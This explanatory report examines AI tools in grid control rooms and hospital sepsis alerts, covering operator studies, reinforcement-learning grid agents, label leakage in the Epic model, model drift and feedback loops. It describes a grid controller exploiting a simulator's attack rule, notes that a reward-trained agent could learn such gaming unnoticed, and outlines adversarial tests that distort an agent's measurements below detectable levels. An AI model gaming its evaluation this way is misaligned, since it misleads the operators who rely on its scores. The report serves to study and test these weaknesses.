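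Viebahn and colleagues recorded how operators work with the tool. An operator first chooses the day and the version of the forecast data. A table then shows the default strategy, with the hours in which congestion would occur, and a second table shows which lines or transformers would be overloaded and by how much. If something has to be done, the operator adds the tool's strategies to the first table, compares them, and checks the predicted load on individual pieces of equipment under the preferred one. Finally, a drawing of the substation shows which switches to move. The tool does not move them itself, so the operator has to arrange the work with colleagues and can give switching directions by telephone.

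This is loosely coupled decision support. A bad suggestion made hours ahead takes effect only if an experienced operator accepts it, and the operator can check its predicted effect with an ordinary power-flow calculation without knowing how the search found it. Showing evidence for and against several options, instead of one answer to accept or reject, is also meant to reduce both blind acceptance and blind rejection.

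The weak point is an early step, the choice of data source. Viebahn and colleagues note that this is the only action that determines what all the later screens show. An operator who picks an outdated forecast will see tables and drawings that agree with one another but are all wrong. MISO's engineers had a similar problem in 2003 with their outdated network model.

*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) credits GridOptions with showing that even simple switching strategies could cut line congestion by 10 to 20 per cent. That is a useful gain for something that costs almost nothing, but the figure measures how good the options can be, not how often operators choose well among them.

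### What operators made of it

All eight senior operators who use GridOptions took part in the study by Viebahn and colleagues. Each answered a questionnaire about trust and worked through eleven small tasks in an individual session in the control room. Three then returned for freer tasks and rated the tool's usability and the workload. The researchers chose two of the three because they had done very well in the first round, so that unfamiliarity with the tool wouldn't distort the results, and the third because they had done less well.

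| Measure (0 to 100) | Operators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI tools | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0.0 |

Four operators completed every task without help, and nobody failed one. The study is good evidence that experienced people can operate the tool, but much weaker evidence that they can supervise it. Viebahn and colleagues say that no test included a poor suggestion from the AI, and that a stressful situation might have produced different results. A workload of zero in a calm session is weak evidence of what the workload would be after three lines have tripped.

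Operators sometimes skipped the drawing with the exact switching actions because they already knew what it would show. This could reflect expertise or the loss of a check, and only a test with a wrong drawing could distinguish the two.

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports a survey of 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators regarded automation as essential for a grid whose output changes with the weather, and said that their job now requires more active balancing. They also worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need, partly because earlier tools had overloaded them or grown outdated. The sample is too small to establish how common these views are, and the questionnaires measured attitudes, not performance.

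The Swedish thesis *Being in Control*, which drew on interviews and questionnaires, found that the volatile grid has shifted operators' work from monitoring towards action, but that automation is expected to make the work more passive again and to cause difficulties when systems fail. Bainbridge described a similar tension. If automation does make the work more passive, today's operators may be unusually well prepared to judge an AI's suggestions, while their successors could have less practice.

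TenneT is already considering a more active role for its tool, GridOptions. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, point out that information flows only from the tool to the operator, who can't tell it, for example, to leave one substation alone and search again. After two sessions in which operators thought aloud as they worked, they proposed designs for three situations. A day ahead, when forecasts disagree, the operator and the tool would explore several scenarios. Within the day, they would prepare a series of plans. In real time, after a sudden outage, the operator would limit the search to one region and a few minutes of computing to settle on a single plan.

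The real-time design deserves the most caution. GridOptions protects against over-reliance by giving the operator several options and time to weigh them, and an emergency leaves her with fewer options and less time. The proposal keeps the operator involved, but she would have minutes to make a judgement that operators now make hours ahead.

### Training an agent to run a grid

Researchers also build programs, called agents, that make the switching decisions themselves. They test these agents mainly in Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE launched in 2019. Agents control a simulated grid in five-minute steps while demand, wind and sunshine change and lines go out of service. In the 2026 version, a line trips if it stays overloaded for more than three steps in a row, or at once if it carries more than twice its limit. A simulation run ends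 early if, for example, the simulator can no longer find a workable flow of power.

Many of the agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step the agent receives measurements, such as each line's load as a share of its limit, and picks an action from a list. The simulator calculates the new flows and returns a reward. The agent's goal, as van der Sar and colleagues explain, is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected value of

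*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With *γ* at 0.99, for instance, a reward 100 steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. After many simulated episodes, the agent adjusts its policy towards actions that led to higher totals. Nobody tells it which switch to move.

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) adapts AlphaZero, the program known for mastering chess and Go, to a grid of 14 substations. The agent does nothing until the most heavily loaded line reaches 98 per cent of its limit. It then tests sequences of switching actions in the simulator, running up to 250 simulations per decision, and finds the sequence that keeps the grid running longest. A neural network trains on the first action of each such sequence and so learns to imitate the search.

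Each test scenario lasted 8,064 steps, or 28 days. With no action, the grid survived for 10.5 per cent of that time on average. A well-tuned agent without the look-ahead search reached 91.8 per cent, and the best AlphaZero version reached 98.43 per cent. Zetto and colleagues achieved this by simplifying the reward and the agent's input. A reward of 1 for each step survived and 0 for failure worked better than five more elaborate rewards, and the agent learned fastest when its only input was line loads. They suggest that much of the intelligence in grid control may lie in the search and the physical rules of thumb rather than in the learned policy.

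A November 2026 result on a larger grid, with 118 nodes and 186 lines, supports this. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, built a controller with no learned decision rule. It generates candidate actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. It completed 189 of 208 week-long scenarios in the final test of that year's competition, and 99 per cent of its decisions took under 0.77 seconds. The team also tried adding learned components. One that proposed extra actions brought no detectable gain, one that ranked actions only matched the hand-written formula, and one that chose actions directly got worse with training.

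These findings apply only to the models the two teams tried, and a better learned agent may appear. They are still encouraging for oversight, because a controller that simulates before it acts can store a prediction with every action, such as the load on a line falling from 104 to 91 per cent of its limit. Staff can then compare the prediction with what happened, which is much harder with a neural network that outputs only the action.

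### What a high score leaves out

An average of 98.43 per cent means that scenarios fell short of the full 8,064 steps by an average of 127. Every scenario could have ended about ten and a half hours early, or one in 64 could have collapsed at the start while the rest ran to the end. These results would be very different to a grid operator. Zetto and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 515 steps. As a rough estimate, if all the failed scenarios ended equally early, about 6 per cent failed, each nearly eight days before the end. The 98.43 per cent is also an average of the best points that four training runs reached, so it somewhat overstates their typical performance.

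Counting completed scenarios is more informative, but it requires a great many scenarios. The 2026 controller failed in 19 of 208 simulated weeks, under deliberately harsh conditions. Even a controller that completed all 208 could still have a failure rate of about 1.4 per cent a week, or one failure every sixteen months. Europe's grid operators went more than twenty years without a blackout as severe as the one in 2025, and no benchmark of this size can measure failures that rare.

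More scenarios wouldn't help if they leave out important kinds of failure. The rules described above trip lines for carrying too much power. In Spain, the lines were lightly loaded, and generators disconnected because the voltage was too high. An agent could handle every overload in the benchmark without being tested on that kind of failure.

A controller can also raise its score by exploiting the rules of a simulation. In the 2026 competition, a simulated opponent disconnects lines without warning, but its attack on a region is cancelled if one of the lines it can target there is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues used this rule by deliberately keeping one such line disconnected in each region, and measured the effect over 764 practice scenarios. With this tactic, the controller faced 62 attacks and completed 706 scenarios. Without it, the controller faced 2,378 attacks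 and still completed 679, so most of its success did not depend on the tactic. On a real grid, disconnecting a line would not stop a storm from damaging others, and it would reduce spare capacity.

The team designed the trick deliberately and reported it, but an agent that learns from rewards could learn the same behavior by trial and error. Its ranking would not reveal this, so someone would have to examine which lines it kept open and why.

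The same controller also had a fault during the competition. It estimates how power will shift when a line opens using a set of numbers that should change whenever the grid's connections do. On the competition's platform, these numbers stayed at their starting values, so the controller drew up its candidate actions from an outdated picture of the grid. It still scored well, probably because it checked most candidates with a full simulation before acting, so its score did not reveal the fault.

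### Tests with bad data

So far the agents have received correct measurements, which real control rooms can't count on. AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic control, has designed tests for this problem. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes one that places a second program between the simulated grid and the agent. This program changes the measurements the agent receives but not the grid itself, much as the dirt on the waterworks' sensor changed the reading but not the water.

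The simplest version imitates ordinary faults. It picks one measurement at random moments, sets it to zero in a fifth of cases and otherwise multiplies it by a random error, which lasts half an hour on average. The other two versions imitate an attacker. One slightly alters the measurements at every step to make the agent's best action look unattractive. The other learns when an intervention will do the most damage. Both keep their subtler distortions within 10 per cent, because earlier research found that a state estimator cannot detect errors up to that size.

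Tjhay and colleagues then compare the agent's behaviour with and without the interference. They measure how often it chooses a different action, how different that action is, how much reward it loses, how long the grid survives and how quickly performance recovers. They also look for individual measurements that change the agent's decision unusually often. A grid operator could add a second sensor at those points.

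The 10 per cent limit also matters for human oversight. In the setup assumed for these tests, the agent only recommends an action, and a dispatcher accepts it or looks for an alternative. If the dispatcher sees the same distorted measurements as the agent, the recommendation will look sensible, and the human check adds little unless the dispatcher has another source of information, such as a phone call from a neighbouring control room.

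CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios. These include protocols for measuring operators' trust and workload, but the report gives no results from operators. The project runs until March 2027. *AINETUS*, a set of slides by the project's coordinator, Bessa, also describes a software component that tries to predict when an agent is about to fail. Such a warning would address one of the problems Bainbridge identified, that operators have to take over without preparation. But the warning system could also fail silently, so it would need regular testing, which FirstEnergy's alarm software lacked.

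### Several controllers on one grid

Most of these tests put one agent in charge of one grid. Real grids have many owners, and their software could interact in ways that single-agent tests don't cover. For example, two neighbouring regions might each have a learned controller and a line that provides an alternative route for the other's power. If the northern line became overloaded, the northern controller might switch a substation to move some of the power south. Five minutes later, the southern line could be overloaded, and the southern controller would send the power back. Each controller would be doing what it learned to do, and might have scored well when tested alone.

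Designers can prevent this if one program has data on both regions. The controller by Krame Kadurha and colleagues works out actions for each region separately, then adds a second region's action only if simulation shows that the two together give a better result than the first alone. Separate companies would have to share data and plans to do the same, and in 2003 FirstEnergy and its neighbours struggled to agree by telephone on whether a line had tripped.

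A slower interaction could develop through the market. ERCOT forecasts how much energy batteries will hold, which depends on when their owners charge and discharge them. If many owners adopted similar trading software, their batteries might start to respond to prices at the same moment, while ERCOT's models would have been trained on data from a period when they did not. Both examples are hypothetical, and how large such effects would be on a real grid is unknown.

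Investigators attributed neither the 2003 nor the 2025 blackout to AI. This is weak evidence about the safety of autonomous control, because neither ERCOT nor TenneT describes a machine-learning system that operates switches by itself. For now, AI is more likely to contribute to an outage when an operator relies on a poor forecast or picks a poor option from a well-designed table. An investigator would probably record that as operator error, unless the control room had saved what the tool displayed at the time.

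## The Epic sepsis alert

Grid operators have only begun to use advice from learned models, but American hospitals were much faster to adopt one that warns staff about sepsis, a reaction to infection in which a patient's organs start to fail. *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022) reports that more than 1.7 million Americans develop sepsis each year, and that at least 350,000 adults with it die in hospital or are discharged to a hospice. Early antibiotics and fluids improve the odds of survival, but sepsis is hard to recognise in time because a fever or a fast pulse can have many other causes.

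Hospitals had long screened for sepsis with SIRS, a simple rule that counts signs of inflammation. In 2018 Epic Systems released a machine-learning alternative as part of its patient-record software, which 56 per cent of US hospitals and health systems use, according to TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the sepsis model by June 2021, when researchers at one of them published what they described as its first independent validation.

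### From patient record to alert

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of learned model. It multiplies each piece of data by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The data come from the patient's electronic record and include measurements and the antibiotics that clinicians order. The software recalculates the score about every 15 minutes. If the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, an alert prompts a nurse or doctor to consider sepsis, so the model is decision support, like TenneT's GridOptions.

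Epic set the model's weights using past patients from three healthcare organisations. According to TechTarget, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who later tested the model, said Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

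### What the Michigan researchers counted

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis along with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7 per cent) involved sepsis.

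Researchers usually summarise such a model's performance by its area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63. Epic's internal documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The model found far fewer than 63 per cent of the patients at risk, although some press reports interpreted the AUC that way.

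Michigan Medicine had set its alert threshold at 6. The paper reports the number of alerts and missed cases, and the other figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. Those 843 made up 12 per cent of its 6,971 alerts, a share known as the positive predictive value. A clinician would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Random alerts on the same number of stays would have found about 460 cases, so the model found a little less than twice as many.

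The absence of an alert was also weak evidence that a patient did not have sepsis. Of the patients without an alert, 5.4 per cent had sepsis, compared with 6.6 per cent of all patients. A nurse who was reassured by the lack of an alert would have made much the same mistake as FirstEnergy's operators in 2003.

Eight patients per case is also an optimistic figure, because it assumes that staff examine each patient once and that sepsis at any later point in the stay counts as a success. If staff re-examined patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

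Some of these false alarms are unavoidable because most patients don't have sepsis. If *p* is the share of patients with sepsis, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity (the share of patients without sepsis who trigger no alert, 83 per cent at Michigan), then

positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

When sepsis occurs in 7 per cent of hospital stays, even an alert with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent would be right only 38 per cent of the time when it fired.

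A more important measure is how often an alert gives staff information they lack. In 660 of the 843 cases the model found, the patient had received timely antibiotics anyway. The model might have helped in the other 183, one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

Staff who get mostly false alarms tend to stop responding, which is known as alert fatigue. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 per cent in the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. At another large health system, staff acknowledged only 13 per cent of alerts in 2023. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary that reports this figure, attributes it to workload as well as the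 model. But Epic's own analysis found that its model flagged 27 per cent fewer patients than older methods such as SIRS, its director of nursing told Healthcare IT News in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*.

### Scores that follow the doctor's orders

Suppose a doctor thinks at 10:00 a.m. that a patient looks ill, and orders antibiotics and a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood). The antibiotic order enters the record, and at 10:15 the patient's score passes 6. At 2:00 p.m., new test results show a failing organ, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A validation that counts every score before 2:00 p.m. would credit the model with nearly four hours' warning, although the doctor learned nothing from the score.

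Researchers call this label leakage, because the data given to the model already contain traces of the answer. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect using data from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9 per cent of which involved sepsis. They scored the same model three times, each time with an earlier cut-off. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they took as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

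| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest cut-off, 5 per cent of alerts were right, about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so an alert at that stage did not help staff identify who had it. In 85 per cent of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the definition, so a good deal of the model's performance in the middle row reflects their work.

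The last row may somewhat understate the performance of Epic's model. A lactate test, the most common first order, doesn't always mean that a doctor suspects sepsis. The record also contains less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To separate this effect from leakage, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but less than the AUC of Epic's model did. Missing data therefore probably explains much of the drop in Epic's model, and leakage the rest.

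### Who could have checked

The model was a weighted sum, so its mathematics did not stop anyone from finding this out. Epic said in a statement quoted by TechTarget that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and the inputs. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) adds that clinicians could hover over the score to see what went into it, and that hospitals had a tool for testing the model on their own patients.

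The alert was opaque mostly to outsiders, because of trade secrecy. Epic kept its accuracy figures and training details on a website for customers, so independent researchers could not compare them with results from elsewhere. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) quotes the Michigan researchers' concern about confidential performance documents that have not been peer-reviewed.

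Access to the formula didn't guarantee that a hospital would check the model. The hospital still needed its own definition of sepsis, the time of every order, and staff who could compare them. Many hospitals install such tools without testing them on their own patients, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the Epic model as one example of an "accountability vacuum", where nobody is clearly responsible for validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical AI system.

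### Epic's reply and its second model

Epic disputed the 2021 study. Its spokesperson said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The spokesperson also said the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had picked a threshold that flagged many patients.

The point about the 183 patients is fair, though staff would have had to respond to a great many alerts to help them. The complaint about the threshold is weaker, since 6 was within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8, and the AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on a threshold. Tuning might well have helped, because the model's accuracy varied by hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a nine-hospital study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer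 patients. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh conceded that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, since the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

Epic started work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the study appeared, and released it in 2022, the company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). In company documents obtained by STAT (*Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*), Epic advised hospitals to train the new model on their own patients. Epic also changed its definition of sepsis onset and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. The new version combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones, so its calculations are harder to follow than a weighted sum.

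The new model is also a better predictor. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, with the old model running in the background. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

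Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the revised model on patients in real time without showing clinicians the scores. In 198,494 visits to Massachusetts hospitals, its AUC was 0.89. This hardly changed when they counted only scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. The revision seems to have removed most of the leakage.

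Both results depend on a definition called Sepsis-3, which researchers apply to records by looking for patients who received cultures and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated therefore count as not having it, so these studies can't show whether the model finds cases that clinicians miss altogether. Results also vary with the definition. When Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same patients, they found between 2,366 and 5,832 cases, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

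### Alerts per case

False alarms remain common with the new model. In the four-system study, with thresholds set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis within the next 12 hours.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the new model's measured performance depended heavily on how they counted its predictions. They tested it on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, without training it on local patients. When they counted each stay once, by its highest score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every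 true one.

The first method overstates the model's performance for two reasons. For patients who develop sepsis, it does not count false alerts from more than eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis typically left after about five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences over a shift.

Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting repeated alerts to reduce the burden. In the Boston data, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the AUC to 0.53, because an early false alarm could suppress a later, correct one. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore test the system with muting on, as well as the model itself. Local training might improve these numbers, but it wouldn't remove the conflict between reducing interruptions and giving timely warnings.

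An alert that comes before the formal onset of sepsis may still come after a good clinician would have acted. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases and suggested starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Dutta and colleagues report a median warning of 3.4 hours before onset at a balanced threshold. Such warnings may still be useful, because noticing the signs on a busy ward is harder than reading a case summary. But the comparison suggests that researchers should measure warnings against the time when a good clinician would act.

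In August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 healthcare organisations still using the first model and 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, using the new version.

### Whether alerts save lives

None of these evaluations of the new model measured its effect on deaths, and a better AUC doesn't show that more patients survive. Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins researchers developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review, reports that TREWS was used at five hospitals with about 590,000 patients and had a positive predictive value of about 27 per cent, or just under four alerts per case. In 2022 Adams and colleagues reported that patients with sepsis were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours. STAT's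 *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that Bayesian Health, a company with origins at Johns Hopkins, announced in May 2026 that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared its sepsis-flagging device.

The TREWS result is an association, because the study didn't randomize which alerts got a prompt response. A ward with enough nurses to answer an alert quickly may also give better care in other ways. Statistical adjustment can reduce this problem but can't eliminate it.

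Some evidence favours Epic's original model. Cull and colleagues reported in 2023 that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44 per cent after one hospital introduced alerts based on it. Dutta and colleagues caution that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff who are more alert to sepsis may record milder cases. If a hospital records 100 cases and 20 deaths one year, then 150 cases and 20 deaths the next because it includes 50 mild cases it would previously have missed, its death rate falls from 20 to 13 per cent.

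## Clinical models that degrade after deployment

A clinical model that passes a careful test can still become inaccurate within a few years, even if its code stays the same, because patients, equipment or practice have changed since training. Researchers call this drift. The surge of Epic sepsis alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic was easy to spot because nurses had to deal with the alerts, but staff find drift that makes a model miss more patients only if they look for it.

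### Drift without a fault

Suppose a hospital laboratory replaces an analyser and gives its lactate test a new code in the patient record. The hospital's sepsis model still looks for the old code, finds no result and substitutes a typical value, which is a common way to handle missing data. It continues to produce scores between 0 and 100 without an error message, but the scores of the sickest patients are now too low.

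An error caused by a revised data standard is simple to repair once someone finds it. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) notes that correcting such technical errors can restore some models' performance. Changes in the patients or their care are harder to fix. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, lists a different mix of patients, a new scanner and an updated definition of a disease as examples. Better treatment can also make a model less accurate. If a new drug halves the deaths from a disease, a model trained on older records will overestimate the risk of death for patients who take the drug.

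The usual accuracy measure, AUC, can miss such a change. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. The researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and simulated its use from 2018 to 2023. Its AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, rose from 0.860 to 0.875. But the average error in the number of beds needed each day went from almost zero to 7.4. Most of the deterioration occurred between 2020 and 2022.

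Both results can be true because a model can rank patients correctly while misjudging the size of their risks. If it gives two patients chances of admission of 20 and 40 per cent when the true chances have fallen to 10 and 20, it still ranks them correctly but predicts twice as many admissions as it should. The comparison slightly overstates the decline, because the near-zero error was measured on the model's own training data and some gap would have appeared with any new patients. Retraining every six months raised the AUC to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better.

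Drift is common but not inevitable. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study that followed four models across 1.83 million records for two and a half years and found a gradual decline, most noticeable after one year. In a better-known result, Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91 per cent of 128 model-dataset combinations. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that those combinations came from several fields, so the figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade.

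### How a useful model spoils its own records

A model can also change the data that people later use to judge it. In a hypothetical hospital, a model predicts kidney injury and flags 100 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk. At first staff don't see the flags. The hospital then turns on the alerts, and doctors give every flagged patient extra care that prevents two-thirds of the injuries.

| Patients | Kidney injuries before the alerts | Kidney injuries with the alerts |
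|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged | 60 | 20 |
| 900 not flagged | 40 | 40 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 60 |

The alerts have spared 40 patients a kidney injury, but the model's measured performance has become much worse. Its sensitivity has fallen from 60 per cent, when it flagged 60 of the 100 patients who developed an injury, to 33 per cent, now that it flags 20 of 60. The share of its alerts followed by an injury has dropped from 60 to 20 per cent. An analyst who saw only these figures would conclude that the model had drifted and would probably retrain it on recent records.

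In those records, the kind of patients the model used to flag have a 20 per cent risk of injury. If the hospital sends alerts only for risks above 30 per cent, the retrained model won't flag them. Doctors then stop giving the extra care, and 60 of the next 100 such patients develop an injury. Later retraining might restore the alerts, and the cycle could then begin again.

The retrained model's estimate of 20 per cent is correct only as the risk in a hospital where an alert prompts treatment. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains that this is the wrong number to show doctors, because they take a score to mean the risk under ordinary care, without the model's help, and use it to decide whether the patient needs extra care.

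*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this kind of feedback loop self-negating and gives the example of a readmission model whose warnings lead to follow-up care that keeps patients out of hospital. Its example of the opposite kind, a self-fulfilling loop, is a model that predicts death. If a team treats a patient less intensively because the predicted risk is high, the patient is more likely to die, and the death counts as a correct prediction. A self-fulfilling loop is more dangerous for oversight because the model's measured accuracy improves as it harms patients.

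### The intensive-care simulation

Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, estimated how large these effects could be. They used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and models that predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. They simulated doctors acting on the predictions, varying how often the doctors followed them and how well the treatment worked. They set each model to catch 90 per cent of cases and measured how its specificity changed.

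| Scenario | Effect |
|---|---|
| Staff use a model that predicts death, then developers retrain it once | It loses 9 to 39% of its specificity |
| Staff use a kidney-injury model, then developers train a new model to predict death | The new model loses 8 to 15% of its specificity |
| Staff use both models at once | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28% |

A loss of specificity means more false alarms. If it fell from 80 to 60 per cent, for instance, false alarms would double.

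The second scenario matters even to hospitals that have never retrained a model. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, so the records no longer show how dangerous the early signs were. A team building a new model from those records may not know that another model influenced them. In the third scenario, if doctors act on the kidney warning, the patient's condition changes and the risk of death calculated that morning is out of date. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* notes that the remedy, collecting fresh data before each prediction, can be costly or impractical.

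The ranges are wide because they depend on how doctors respond and how well treatment works, and as Vaid and colleagues say, hospitals rarely know either in advance. The study shows that the effect can be large, but it doesn't measure the effect in any real hospital, and it covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive-care data. Still, it found no updating method that worked in every case, which is a problem for the standard advice to retrain a model when it drifts. Retraining helped the emergency admission model, but that was a simulation in which nobody had acted on the predictions.

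### Keeping some records clean

Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model, so that developers know which patients it affected. This is sensible but incomplete, because developers who then leave those patients out of the training data lose many of the highest-risk patients, whom the model most needs to recognise. *Ethical considerations* adds that recording each intervention is often impractical, particularly in Britain, where most healthcare settings lack the digital systems for it.

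That paper instead proposes a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom the hospital calculates no scores. Their records show what happens under ordinary care, so developers can safely retrain the model on them. But to keep the tool accurate for others, these patients go without it, even though it might have helped them. A larger group gives better data sooner but leaves more people without the tool.

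How much patients lose by being in a hold-out group depends on whether the tool works, which in most cases nobody has established. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to registered prospective trials. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. For the rest, a hold-out group would also provide the missing comparison between patients treated with and without the tool. A hold-out group is much harder to justify where good trials have shown that a model saves lives.

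A hospital also needs to know whether it has a feedback problem. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a way to test for one and cites earlier work in which naive updating made models worse.

### How long it takes to notice

Even without feedback, confirming a decline takes a long time. Suppose a model's sensitivity was 80 per cent at launch and has fallen to 70 per cent. The hospital wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this (the power of the test) and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (its significance level). The standard formula for the number of true cases it needs is

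*n* = [(1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

where *p*₀ is the old sensitivity and *p*₁ the new one. The number 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent level and 0.84 to the 80 per cent power. With *p*₀ at 0.8 and *p*₁ at 0.7, *n* comes to about 137.

These 137 patients all have the condition. If 2 per cent of patients have it, the hospital needs data on about 6,850 patients, which takes 137 days at 50 patients a day. In that time, the model would miss about 41 cases, compared with 27 at its old sensitivity.

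Other assumptions change the answer a good deal. At the 7 per cent rate of sepsis in the Michigan study, the same hospital would need only 39 days. But detecting a fall from 80 to 75 per cent would take about 528 cases, or nearly a year and a half at one case a day. If the model had worsened only for a group that makes up a tenth of the cases, confirming a fall to 70 per cent within that group would take almost four years. The formula also treats the original 80 per cent as exact, although it is an estimate too.

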